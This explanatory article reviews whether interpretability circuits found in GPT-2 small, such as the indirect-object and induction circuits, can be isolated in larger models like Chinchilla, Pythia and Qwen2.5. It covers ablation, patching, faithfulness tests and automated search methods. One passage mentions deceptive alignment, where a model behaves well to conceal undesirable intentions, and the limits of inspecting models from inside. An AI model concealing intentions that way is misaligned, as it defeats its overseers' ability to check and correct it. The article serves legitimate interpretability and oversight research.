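# Can circuits found in small language models be isolated in frontier-scale ones?

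## What a circuit is and what isolating one means

A circuit is a subset of a neural network's parts, and the connections between them, that carries out one specified task, which can be as narrow as completing a sentence with the right name. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs, have found circuits in small language models. The best known is in GPT-2 small, a model with about 117 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that OpenAI released in 2019. Frontier-scale models, those about as large as the most capable models of their time, are far bigger. Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained in 2022, has 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many, and developers mostly do not disclose the figure for newer systems. Whether anyone can find, isolate and verify circuits in models of that size is an open question.

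### The transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. These scores are called logits, and a final step converts them to probabilities. A stack of layers sits between the tokens and the logits.

Circuit research mostly follows the description of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum at each token position. Every layer takes its input from this sum and adds its output to it. Each layer contains attention heads followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The heads work side by side to move information from earlier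 token positions to later ones, and each head has attention weights that set how much it takes from each position. The MLP, a wide row of simple units called neurons, then transforms the information at each position separately. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the residual stream into logits.

Because the residual stream is a sum, whatever a part adds stays there unless a later part cancels it. A head in the second layer can therefore directly affect both a head in the fortieth layer and the logits.

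### Ablation and patching

Researchers draw the model as a graph, with its parts as nodes and an edge wherever the output of one part can contribute to the input of another. A circuit is a sparse subgraph responsible for a given behaviour (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026). The nodes are usually attention heads and MLPs, though some researchers use single neurons or even finer units. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of how GPT-2 small identifies an indirect object, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) treated each head at each token position as a separate node.

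Isolating a circuit means finding a subset of the model's parts, showing that this subset does the task without the rest of the model, and showing that the model fails at the task without the subset. All three steps depend on switching parts off, which researchers can do in more than one way.

Ablation removes a part's contribution, most crudely by setting its output to zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zeroing, perhaps because later parts rely on the average output of earlier ones as a constant offset, which zeroing also removes. They instead replaced the output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes information that varies between prompts, such as which name a head passes on, but preserves what is constant across them, such as the fact that the head passes on a name.

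Activation patching replaces the output, or activation, of one part of a model on one prompt with that part's activation on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and stores the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one part's activation with the stored one. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that part carries information about the landmark. The experimenter repeats this for every other part. The experiment detects only parts that respond to the difference between the two prompts, so the choice of the other prompt determines what it can find. Using an Italian translation of the Colosseum sentence instead of the Louvre prompt would identify parts that track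 the language.

Patching can also run in two directions. Putting activations from a corrupted prompt into a clean run ("noising") shows which parts the behaviour needs. Putting clean activations into a corrupted run ("denoising") shows which parts are enough to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two are not symmetric. If part C produces the right output only when parts A and B both supply the right input, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. Restoring only one does not repair the behaviour, so denoising misses both. If C needs only one of the two, denoising finds both and noising finds neither. Redundant heads fit this second case, so a search that uses only noising will tend to miss them.

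A part of a model can affect the output by more than one route. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, a study of Chinchilla, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) explain this with three nodes, where A feeds B both directly and through C. Changing A and recomputing everything after it gives A's total effect on B. Changing only what B receives directly from A, while C stays as it was, gives the direct effect. In a transformer, the direct effect is easy to measure because B's input is a sum. The experimenter subtracts A's original output from that input and adds A's output on the other prompt. A head with almost no direct effect on the logits can still affect them greatly through the heads that use its output.

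The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". Each part adds to the residual stream, so it contributes a roughly fixed amount to this difference. Its effect on probabilities is less consistent. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But the logit difference can mislead, because a patch that merely damages the model will lower the logit of a confident wrong answer, which looks like progress towards the right one.

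### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a candidate circuit, which have become standard. F(M) is the average logit difference of the whole model M over the task's prompts, and F(C) is the same quantity when everything outside the circuit C is ablated.

Faithfulness asks how closely the circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour on the task. Wang and colleagues measured the gap |F(M) − F(C)|. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use a ratio:

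(F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

where F(∅) is the score with every part ablated. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the model. Values above 1 can occur, because some heads consistently push towards the wrong answer. A circuit that omits them may outscore the whole model while describing it less accurately. Mueller and colleagues therefore report two scores, one that rewards finding the parts that help and one that counts any departure from the model's behaviour as an error.

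A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task. A faithful circuit can be incomplete. If a model has two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, either of which is enough, then C₁ alone is perfectly faithful but only half of the mechanism. To test completeness, researchers remove the same set of parts K from both the circuit and the model, and check that |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| stays small for every K inside the circuit. If K is all of C₁, the circuit has nothing left while the model still has C₂, so the difference is large.

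Completeness is hard to test because it must hold for every subset K of the circuit. A circuit of 26 parts has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues sampled them at random, by functional group, and with a greedy search for the worst case. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) note in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that researchers seldom run this test because it is complex and resource-intensive. Reported circuits are therefore often known to be faithful but have not been tested for completeness.

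Minimality requires that a circuit contain no idle parts. For each part v, there must be some set K of other parts in the circuit whose removal makes v matter, so that |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. K is needed because parts can be redundant. In the model with twin circuits, removing one part of C₁ changes nothing unless C₂ is removed too.

Many studies do not claim to have found the smallest possible circuit, and researchers have not agreed on how small a circuit must be. Tigges and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance with no more than 5% of its edges. Heimersheim and Nanda would be more impressed by a circuit that kept 80% of the performance with 1% of the model's parts than by one that kept 90% with 10%.

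### Features and superposition

Heads and MLPs are parts of the architecture, but they need not be the units in which a trained model computes. Many researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input that the model represents, and usually assume that each feature is a direction in activation space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed with small artificial networks that a model can represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones it can hold grows exponentially with n. Because these directions overlap slightly, one active feature looks like a faint trace of others, but this interference stays low as long as few features are active at once. In one example, a network had to fit five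 features into two dimensions. When the features were often active, it represented only the two most important. At 80% sparsity it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon. Elhage, Hume and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how far these results carry over to real networks.

If real networks do the same, a single neuron will respond to several unrelated things, and an MLP with thousands of neurons makes a poor node for a circuit. Sparse autoencoders are networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and researchers can use those features as nodes. Transcoders imitate an MLP layer using a few active features that are easier to interpret. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses them to trace computations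 through MLP layers. Researchers disagree about whether the learned features are the right units. Mueller and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons at locating the variables a task depends on.

### Four claims about scale

Someone who says that a circuit "scales" to a larger model may be making any of four claims:

1. Same algorithm: the larger model solves the task by the same steps as the small one.
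2. Location: researchers can find the parts that carry out those steps.
3. Small subgraph: those parts form a small and faithful subgraph.
4. Explanation: people can say what each part computes on any input.

Evidence about a circuit's algorithm, location, or size is often poor evidence about the other two. Tigges and colleagues found that, during training, the heads performing a given role can change while the overall algorithm stays the same, so knowing the algorithm isn't enough to identify the heads. Patching may also find thousands of components with real effects, which would show where the behavior is computed without isolating a small subgraph.

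A small subgraph can be found without an explanation of what its parts do. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes a search program that picked 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small for one task. Earlier researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and the explanation of what they do came from those researchers. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) treats finding the subgraph and explaining its parts as separate processes.

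Explanation is the most demanding of the four. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making partly as the ability to predict its behaviour from its mechanisms, even on arbitrary inputs. Patching alone cannot establish that ability, because its results hold only for the kind of prompts the experimenter used. Lieberum and colleagues similarly complained that earlier circuit studies usually traced how information moved between parts and gave less attention to what the information was.

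### The size of the search

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP. That makes 156 parts and about 12,000 pairs of parts that might be connected. Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 heads and one MLP, which makes 5,200 parts and about 13.5 million pairs. It has about 33 times as many parts as GPT-2 small and about 1,100 times as many pairs.

These are rough upper counts, because heads in the same layer run in parallel and cannot feed one another. Within a layer, only the MLP can use the heads' output. Leaving out pairs of heads in the same layer removes about 800 pairs from GPT-2 small and 160,000 from Chinchilla, which changes the totals little. Counting each head's three inputs separately raises the total, which is why the 32,000 connections that Conmy and colleagues searched in GPT-2 small exceed the number of pairs.

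With growth on this scale, even a small percentage of the pairs can be too many to examine by hand. Five per cent is about 600 connections in GPT-2 small, which a patient person could go through, but about 676,000 in Chinchilla.

Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for every part and every prompt. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron nodes on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, counting each neuron once per token position. Their method builds on attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every node at once from two forward runs and one backward run. The estimate for each node is the change in its activation between the two prompts, multiplied by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with that activation.

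The estimate is good only where the response is nearly linear. When a head's attention weights are near their maximum, the gradient is almost zero and the method can miss a node that matters. It can also miss a node whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, because a slight error in either is then large relative to their sum. Kramár and colleagues corrected for both problems and used exact patching to check the nodes that the estimate ranked highest. In a test on GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) traces 80% of the error to four components, so the errors may be concentrated in a few places. The number of parts therefore makes an exhaustive search impractical, but it does not rule out a good approximate one.

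### Inspecting models from inside and outside

Much of the interest in this question comes from people who want to check a model for reasoning that its output does not reveal. Sharkey and colleagues list monitoring AI systems for signs of cognition related to dangerous behaviour as one of the field's goals. Lieberum and colleagues had deceptive alignment in mind, where a model behaves well to conceal undesirable intentions. Such a model's behaviour would reveal little about those intentions, so an inspector would have to examine its computation.

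A circuit's faithfulness on a few hundred similar prompts gives an inspector little evidence about a prompt that nobody thought to try, and an incomplete circuit could omit the parts the inspector is looking for. The inspector therefore needs something close to the explanation claim, along with a completeness test, which researchers seldom run even on small models.

Access is another obstacle. Ablation and patching require reading and overwriting a model's activations during a run, which in practice means having its weights. Companies that sell closed models as a service generally return only the output, so outside researchers work on open models, whose weights anyone can download. Mueller and colleagues chose four open models for their benchmark, ranging from GPT-2 small to a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The researchers who studied Chinchilla all worked at Google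 DeepMind, which has not released the model's weights, so nobody outside the company can repeat their experiments.

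## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object. One way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. The prompts came from 15 templates filled with random first names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56. Both results compare only the two names. The model's average probability for the right name was 49%. In a later study, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), GPT-2 small got 79.7% of prompts right on the same task.

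### From the repeated name to the answer

The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven groups. A head sets its attention weights by comparing a vector from the current position, the query, with a vector from each position it can attend to, the key. It then passes on a third vector, the value, from the positions with the highest weights. Earlier heads can affect a later head through its queries, keys or values.

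Three duplicate-token heads, in layers 0 and 3 (of 12, numbered from 0), attend from the second "John" to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream.

Four induction heads in layers 5 and 6 supply the same information in a different way. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the current one last time and raises that token's logit, so if B followed A earlier in the text, B becomes more likely after the next A. This mechanism needs two heads in different layers. A previous-token head writes information about each token into the position after it, and the induction head then attends to a position whose preceding token matches the current one.

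In the example sentence, two previous-token heads write information about the first "John" into the position of "and". At the second "John", the induction heads attend to that "and". Attending to "and" would ordinarily make it more likely as the next word, but here later heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads produce this pointer. Two of the four induction heads also fit the definition only loosely.

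Induction heads are also the best-known candidate for a circuit that exists in models of every size. Olsson and colleagues proposed that they might account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets more text. Their evidence was causal in small models and mostly correlational in large ones. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), ablating all the induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on sequences of synthetic tokens. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of other heads did little harm, so the damage was specific to induction heads, at least on this artificial task.

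In GPT-2 small, four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) in layers 7 and 8 carry the information about "John" to the end of the sentence. They are active at the final "to" and attend mostly to the second "John". Their output changes the queries of the name-mover heads, which then attend less to "John". It contains two signals, one for the name itself and one for its position. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in activations from sentences with different names or swapped positions, and found that a simple sum fits the results well:

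logit difference ≈ 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T

P is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is inverted. T is 1 if the name signal is correct, 0 if it is for an unrelated name, and −1 if it is inverted. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. With both signals inverted, the model preferred "John" by 3.16, almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

Three name-mover heads in layers 9 and 10 complete the task. They attend from the final "to" to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy the name to the output. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues applied the heads' weight matrices directly to a name's representation. The same name appeared among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to, perhaps because hedging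 reduces the penalty for confident mistakes in training. The remaining eight heads are backup name movers, which take over when the regular ones are knocked out.

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backward from the logits using a technique they call path patching, which measures the direct effect of one head on another. They ran the model on the original prompt and on a version with three unrelated names, and stored the activations. Then they reran the original prompt with one head's output taken from the other version and every other head frozen, and recorded the receiving head's resulting query, key or value. They inserted that activation into an otherwise normal run to measure how much the connection mattered to the answer. They first found the name movers, then followed the name movers' queries back to the S-inhibition heads, and the S-inhibition heads' values back to the duplicate-token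 and induction heads.

### How well the circuit passed its tests

The 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144. Wang and colleagues put the circuit's share at 1.1%, because they count each head separately at each token position and most heads belong to the circuit at only one position. Neither figure includes the MLPs, which they left running throughout. Removing any single MLP after the first did little damage, but removing all of them after the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name. The circuit is therefore a subset of the attention heads that works with every MLP in place, and the MLPs' contribution remains unexplained.

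The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it recovered 87%. A simpler version with 13 heads, which left out the backup and negative name movers among others, was more faithful, with a gap of only 0.1. But when Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the simpler circuit and from the full model, the model did much better, which showed that the simpler circuit was missing parts the model could use.

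The 26-head circuit did well on this completeness test when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole groups. It failed when a greedy search chose the heads. In the worst case, the circuit and the model differed by 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The sets it found mixed heads from several groups, and they could not say what the circuit was missing. The 13-head circuit did about as badly under this search, so adding heads had not fixed the problem.

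The circuit did better on minimality. Every head in it affected performance once some set of other heads was removed, though sometimes only slightly. Two of the backup heads moved the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41, a change of about 1% of the original score.

Wang and colleagues also reasoned that if the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, as the circuit suggests, repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. When they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they mentioned "John" an extra time instead, the figure was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of repeating the name without knowing the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which their account of the circuit does not cover.

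### Faithfulness depends on the ablation

The 87% also depends on the ablation method. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit with other reasonable methods and got scores ranging from below 0% to above 100%. Wang and colleagues had described connections between heads but ablated whole heads. Ablating connections at the token positions the circuit specifies gave a median well above 100%, even though this method most closely matches what Wang and colleagues had claimed. Ablating at every token position lowered the score. Replacing activations with those from another prompt, rather than with an average, also lowered it, at least when Miller and colleagues ablated whole heads.

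The measured match between circuit and model also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took the ratio of circuit to model. Taking the ratio for each prompt and then averaging gives a substantially higher figure. The ratios for single prompts vary widely, and a few reach tens of thousands of per cent, as can happen when the model's logit difference is close to zero. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, which is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to know what the model will do in a particular case.

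Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Averaging preserves the information that a name should come next, so it tests only which name the model picks. With zeroing, the circuit must also include whatever makes the model produce a name at all. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One connection carried only information about token positions, which is the same for every prompt. Zeroing the connection broke the program, but substituting its activation from another prompt changed nothing. Whether the connection belongs to the "true" circuit therefore depends on the ablation, even though every step of the program is known.

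Differences in method make it hard to compare circuits across models. Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method. If a circuit scores 87% on faithfulness in a small model and 60% in a large one, it may be less faithful in the large one, or the experimenters may have ablated it differently.

### Automating the search

In path patching by hand, a researcher tests every earlier head at each step back from the logits, then judges what to trace next. In Chinchilla, a step could involve testing thousands of heads.

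Conmy and colleagues automated the tracing with ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which works backwards from the output one edge at a time. It replaces the activation on each edge with the one from a corrupted prompt and measures how far the output probabilities move from those of the full model. If the distance grows by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge, and the edges left at the end form the circuit.

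On the indirect-object task, ACDC tended to miss the negative name movers. It never found them when it used the logit difference as its measure, because deleting a head that pushes towards the wrong answer improves the score. When it used the distance between probabilities, it found them only at very low thresholds, which keep more edges. The results also varied with the choice of corrupted prompts.

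ACDC needs one test per edge, or about 32,000 tests in GPT-2 small and, counted the same way, about 40 million in Chinchilla. This growth is closer to quadratic in the number of nodes, although *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) describes it as exponential.

"Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery" proposed edge attribution patching (EAP), which applies the gradient estimate described above to edges rather than nodes, so the same three runs score every edge at once. The experimenter then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores, so a negative name mover's edges can rank as highly as a positive one's.

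EAP's estimates are rough. Syed and colleagues compared them with exact patching in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were on average about twice as large as the real effects. Even so, on two of three tasks, EAP recovered more of the circuits researchers had found by hand than ACDC did. They suggest using EAP to discard most of the edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

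However, matching a hand-found circuit turned out to be a poor test, because a circuit can contain nearly all the right parts and still fail to reproduce the model's behavior if it lacks one that the others depend on. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the indirect-object circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. On another task, subject-verb agreement, EAP appears to have failed because it missed one crucial edge, from the input to the first MLP.

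EAP relies on a single gradient, which can be close to zero even for an edge that matters. EAP-IG (IG stands for integrated gradients) instead averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted input and the clean one. With the usual five points, it takes roughly five times as much compute as EAP, and the number of runs still does not depend on the number of edges. A variant interpolates between activations at each layer instead of between inputs, which multiplies the number of runs by the number of layers, so Chinchilla would need about 400 runs.

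### Which methods work, and on what size of model

In MIB, Mueller and colleagues compared these methods on their four open models. They measured faithfulness for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and took the average distance from perfect faithfulness. A score of 0 is best, and randomly chosen circuits score around 0.7. These are the scores on the indirect-object task:

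| Method | Runs needed | GPT-2 small (117M) | Qwen-2.5 (0.5B) | Gemma-2 (2B) | Llama-3.1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | One per edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |
| EAP | Fixed | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | Fixed × 5 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | Fixed × 5 × layers | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Random circuit | None | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

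Exact patching was already too slow for the 2-billion-parameter model. Its poor score on Qwen-2.5 may be because Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer prompts. It also tests each edge separately, which does not reliably predict the effect of removing many edges at once. The gradient methods ran on all four models, and on this task they scored no worse on the largest model than on the smallest. EAP-IG with interpolated inputs had the best average score across all tasks.

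The scores for Llama-3.1 were worse on harder tasks. On the harder of two sets of school science questions, EAP scored 0.18 and the two versions of EAP-IG scored 0.22 and 0.37. The task seems to matter more than model size, at least up to 8 billion parameters.

These scores are weak evidence that the circuits are small. Each score is an average over all circuit sizes, so circuits with less than 1% of the edges contribute very little. A method whose circuits recovered nothing below 1% of the edges and everything above it would score about 0.01, the same as the best methods on Llama-3.1. In a very large model, even 1% of the edges would be too many to examine by hand.

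Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to solve the indirect-object task with a circuit they had specified in advance, so they could check each method against a known answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the best method scored 0.81, and EAP-IG with interpolated inputs scored 0.71. A method can therefore produce faithful circuits without reliably identifying the right edges. Entrants in a 2025 competition built on the benchmark improved on existing methods by combining several of them and by discarding edges with unstable effects, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025).

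To reduce computation, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, replace interventions with a regression that predicts later activations from earlier ones and keeps only the strongest links. It requires one forward run per prompt and no backward run. On 16 synthetic test cases and the indirect-object task, it recovered circuits about as accurately as EAP-IG in less time, and they have applied it to models with up to 9 billion parameters. But the regression finds correlations between activations, which may not be causal, so an experimenter would still have to ablate the resulting circuit to show that the model uses it.

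## The same circuits looked for in larger Pythia and Qwen2.5 models

Gradient methods such as EAP-IG use little enough compute that researchers can look for the same circuit in many models. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues did this with Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained all the models on the same text and saved 154 snapshots, or checkpoints, of each one during training, so researchers can compare the same circuit at different model sizes and stages of training.

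### Four tasks in the Pythia family

Tigges and colleagues chose four tasks that even small models can do:

| Task | Example prompt | Right continuation | Prompts used | Correlation of circuit size with model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | Mary | 70 | 0.72 |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | he | 70 | 0.6 |
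| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | any number above 32 | 200 | 0.9 |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | are | 200 | 0.72 |

At each checkpoint they ranked the edges with EAP-IG and looked for the smallest circuit that reached 80% of the whole model's score on the task. They searched models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and left out the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter ones because of the computation required. Much of that computation probably comes from repeating the search at so many checkpoints, since a single search in a model of this size is now feasible. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) reports edge circuits for several tasks in Qwen3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters.

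Tigges and colleagues used path patching to trace Pythia-160M's circuit for the indirect-object task backward from the logits, and found nearly the same algorithm as in GPT-2 small. Induction heads feed into S-inhibition heads, which steer name-mover heads towards the right name. Pythia-160M's circuit has no duplicate-token heads, unlike the circuits in GPT-2 small and larger Pythia models. Pythia also has heads that lower the logit of a name that appeared earlier, like GPT-2 small's negative name movers, but they mostly suppress the wrong name and so help with the task.

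To test whether larger models use the same algorithm, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the effect at each step came from heads of the expected type. At the last step, for example, they divided the direct effect of the name movers and the suppressing heads on the logit difference by the direct effect of all heads. This share was above 70%, and the shares at the two earlier steps were generally above 50%. The shares were in these ranges for models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters and stayed steady through training once the circuit had formed.

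This is good evidence that the algorithm carries over to a model more than 17 times as large, at least on one simple task. But heads that fit no known type account for the other 50% of the effect at that step. Tigges and colleagues also fixed the types in advance, so a second mechanism would have shown up only as part of the unexplained effect. They caution that harder tasks, which small models cannot do, may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

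The circuit also appears in GPT-2 Medium, the next size up from GPT-2 small. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports a replication in which every component Wang and colleagues had described was active, with minor differences.

The individual heads are less stable than the algorithm. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which raises the logit of "Friday" after "Thursday" or "12" after "11", lost this behaviour late in training, just as a head in the last layer began to show more of it. The model's performance barely changed. In larger models, the set of components in the circuit changed less during training, although Tigges and colleagues still saw large late changes on the pronoun task. Anyone who monitors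 particular heads would therefore need to check them again whenever the developer trains the model further.

### Circuit size and model size

The correlations in the table are positive for all four tasks, so larger models tended to have larger circuits. Tigges and colleagues suggest that in larger circuits more heads take on the same role, rather than specialising further, and they call this a diffusion of roles. If this continued to frontier scale, researchers would have to find many near-copies of each kind of head.

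However, each correlation rests on only six data points, one for each Pythia size from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Tigges and colleagues reduced each model to one number per task, its average circuit size over all checkpoints. With six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to pass the usual 5% significance test, and only the one for the greater-than task does. The averages also include early checkpoints, where the models could not yet do the task and where Tigges and colleagues say the circuits are generally not meaningful. Pythia-70M has the smallest circuits on the indirect-object task, which it never learned.

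A correlation also cannot show whether circuits grow as a share of the model, because it measures how closely the points follow a line, not how steep the line is. If a circuit grew from 20 parts to 40 while the model grew from 100 parts to 1,000, their sizes would correlate strongly, but the circuit would shrink from 20% of the model to 4%.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to find circuits for copying a sequence of random words, and reported the share of each model's edges kept in the circuits. The model reads six words, then ten others, then the first five again, and has to produce the sixth. They ran the search 15 times in each of five Pythia models, with three samples of words for each of five conditions that differed in how common the words were. The number of edges kept is the share multiplied by the model's total. Overlap is the number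 of edges that two circuits from the same condition have in common, divided by the number that appear in either.

| Model | Layers × heads per layer | Edges in the model | Share kept | Edges kept (approx.) | Overlap between repeated searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 × 8 | 1,324 | 30.9% | 410 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 × 12 | 11,467 | 12.3% | 1,410 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 × 16 | 80,581 | 4.4% | 3,550 | 0.45 |
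| Pythia-1B | 16 × 8 | 10,009 | 9.1% | 910 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 × 16 | 80,581 | 2.8% | 2,260 | 0.39 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the circuit grew about fivefold while the number of edges in the model grew about sixtyfold, so the circuit's share of the edges fell from 31% to 3%. Pythia-1B is an exception because it has fewer layers and heads than Pythia-410M, despite having more parameters. The number of parts therefore predicts circuit size much better than the number of parameters. Across these five models, the correlation between parameters and edges kept is only about 0.2, although Tigges and colleagues counted heads and MLPs rather than edges.

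These sizes depend on ACDC's threshold for deleting an edge, which Bayat Makou and colleagues chose separately for each model. Moving the threshold one step up or down changed a circuit's size by a factor of two or three. That is enough to explain why Pythia-1.4B's circuit is smaller than Pythia-410M's, especially since the 1.4B circuit also reproduces its model's output less accurately, but it is too small to explain an elevenfold fall in the share.

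The falling share of edges supports the claim that circuits are small subgraphs, but the circuits can still be hard to read. Pythia-1.4B's has more than 2,000 edges for a task that consists of repeating a word. In bigger models, circuits may take up an even smaller share of the edges while containing more of them. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* first kept a fixed 2.5% of edges in Qwen3-8B, then looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 0.85. With the second method, circuits for some language tasks did worse on arithmetic, probably because the fixed 2.5% had included edges those language tasks did not need.

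The last column of the table shows a different difficulty. Two searches on the same task with fresh words mostly picked the same edges in Pythia-70M, but in Pythia-1.4B fewer than four in ten of the edges that either search picked were in both circuits. The circuits were still interchangeable in use. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the edges common to most of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. They conclude that ACDC samples from a set of different subgraphs that work equally well. A search in a larger model thus returns one of many workable circuits, and the circuit's size may depend as much on the search as on the model.

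The same study gives a reason to doubt the circuit sizes that Tigges and colleagues reported. In models above 160 million parameters, EAP-IG's circuits recovered only 2 to 15% of the model's accuracy when they were the same size as ACDC's, which recovered 79 to 99%. EAP-IG scores each edge separately, so the edges it keeps may not connect into a working circuit. Tigges and colleagues added edges until the circuit reached 80% of the model's score, so their circuits worked but may have been larger than necessary. If EAP-IG needs more surplus edges in larger models, some of the growth in circuit size they measured came from the method.

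### Grouped-query attention

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that the design of a model's attention heads matters more than its size. In GPT-2 and Pythia, every head computes its own queries, keys and values, an arrangement called multi-head attention. While generating text, a model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and this can take a lot of memory.

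Grouped-query attention shrinks the store by making several heads share one set of keys and values. Each head keeps its own queries. If a layer has h heads and n sets of keys and values, each set serves r = h/n heads, and head i computes

softmax(Qᵢ Kⱼᵀ / √d) Vⱼ, where j = ⌊i/r⌋

Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, d is the length of each query and key vector, and ⌊i/r⌋ is i/r rounded down, which gives the index of the head's group. Two heads in a group can attend to different positions because their queries differ. But they use the same value vector at each position, so damage to the shared values affects the whole group.

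Venkatesh compared three Pythia models with three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. In the largest of these, Qwen2.5-7B, the 28 heads in each layer share four sets of keys and values. According to Venkatesh, most deployed frontier models use grouped-query attention or something similar. If this sharing makes circuits more concentrated, large commercial models may be easier to analyse than you would expect from their size.

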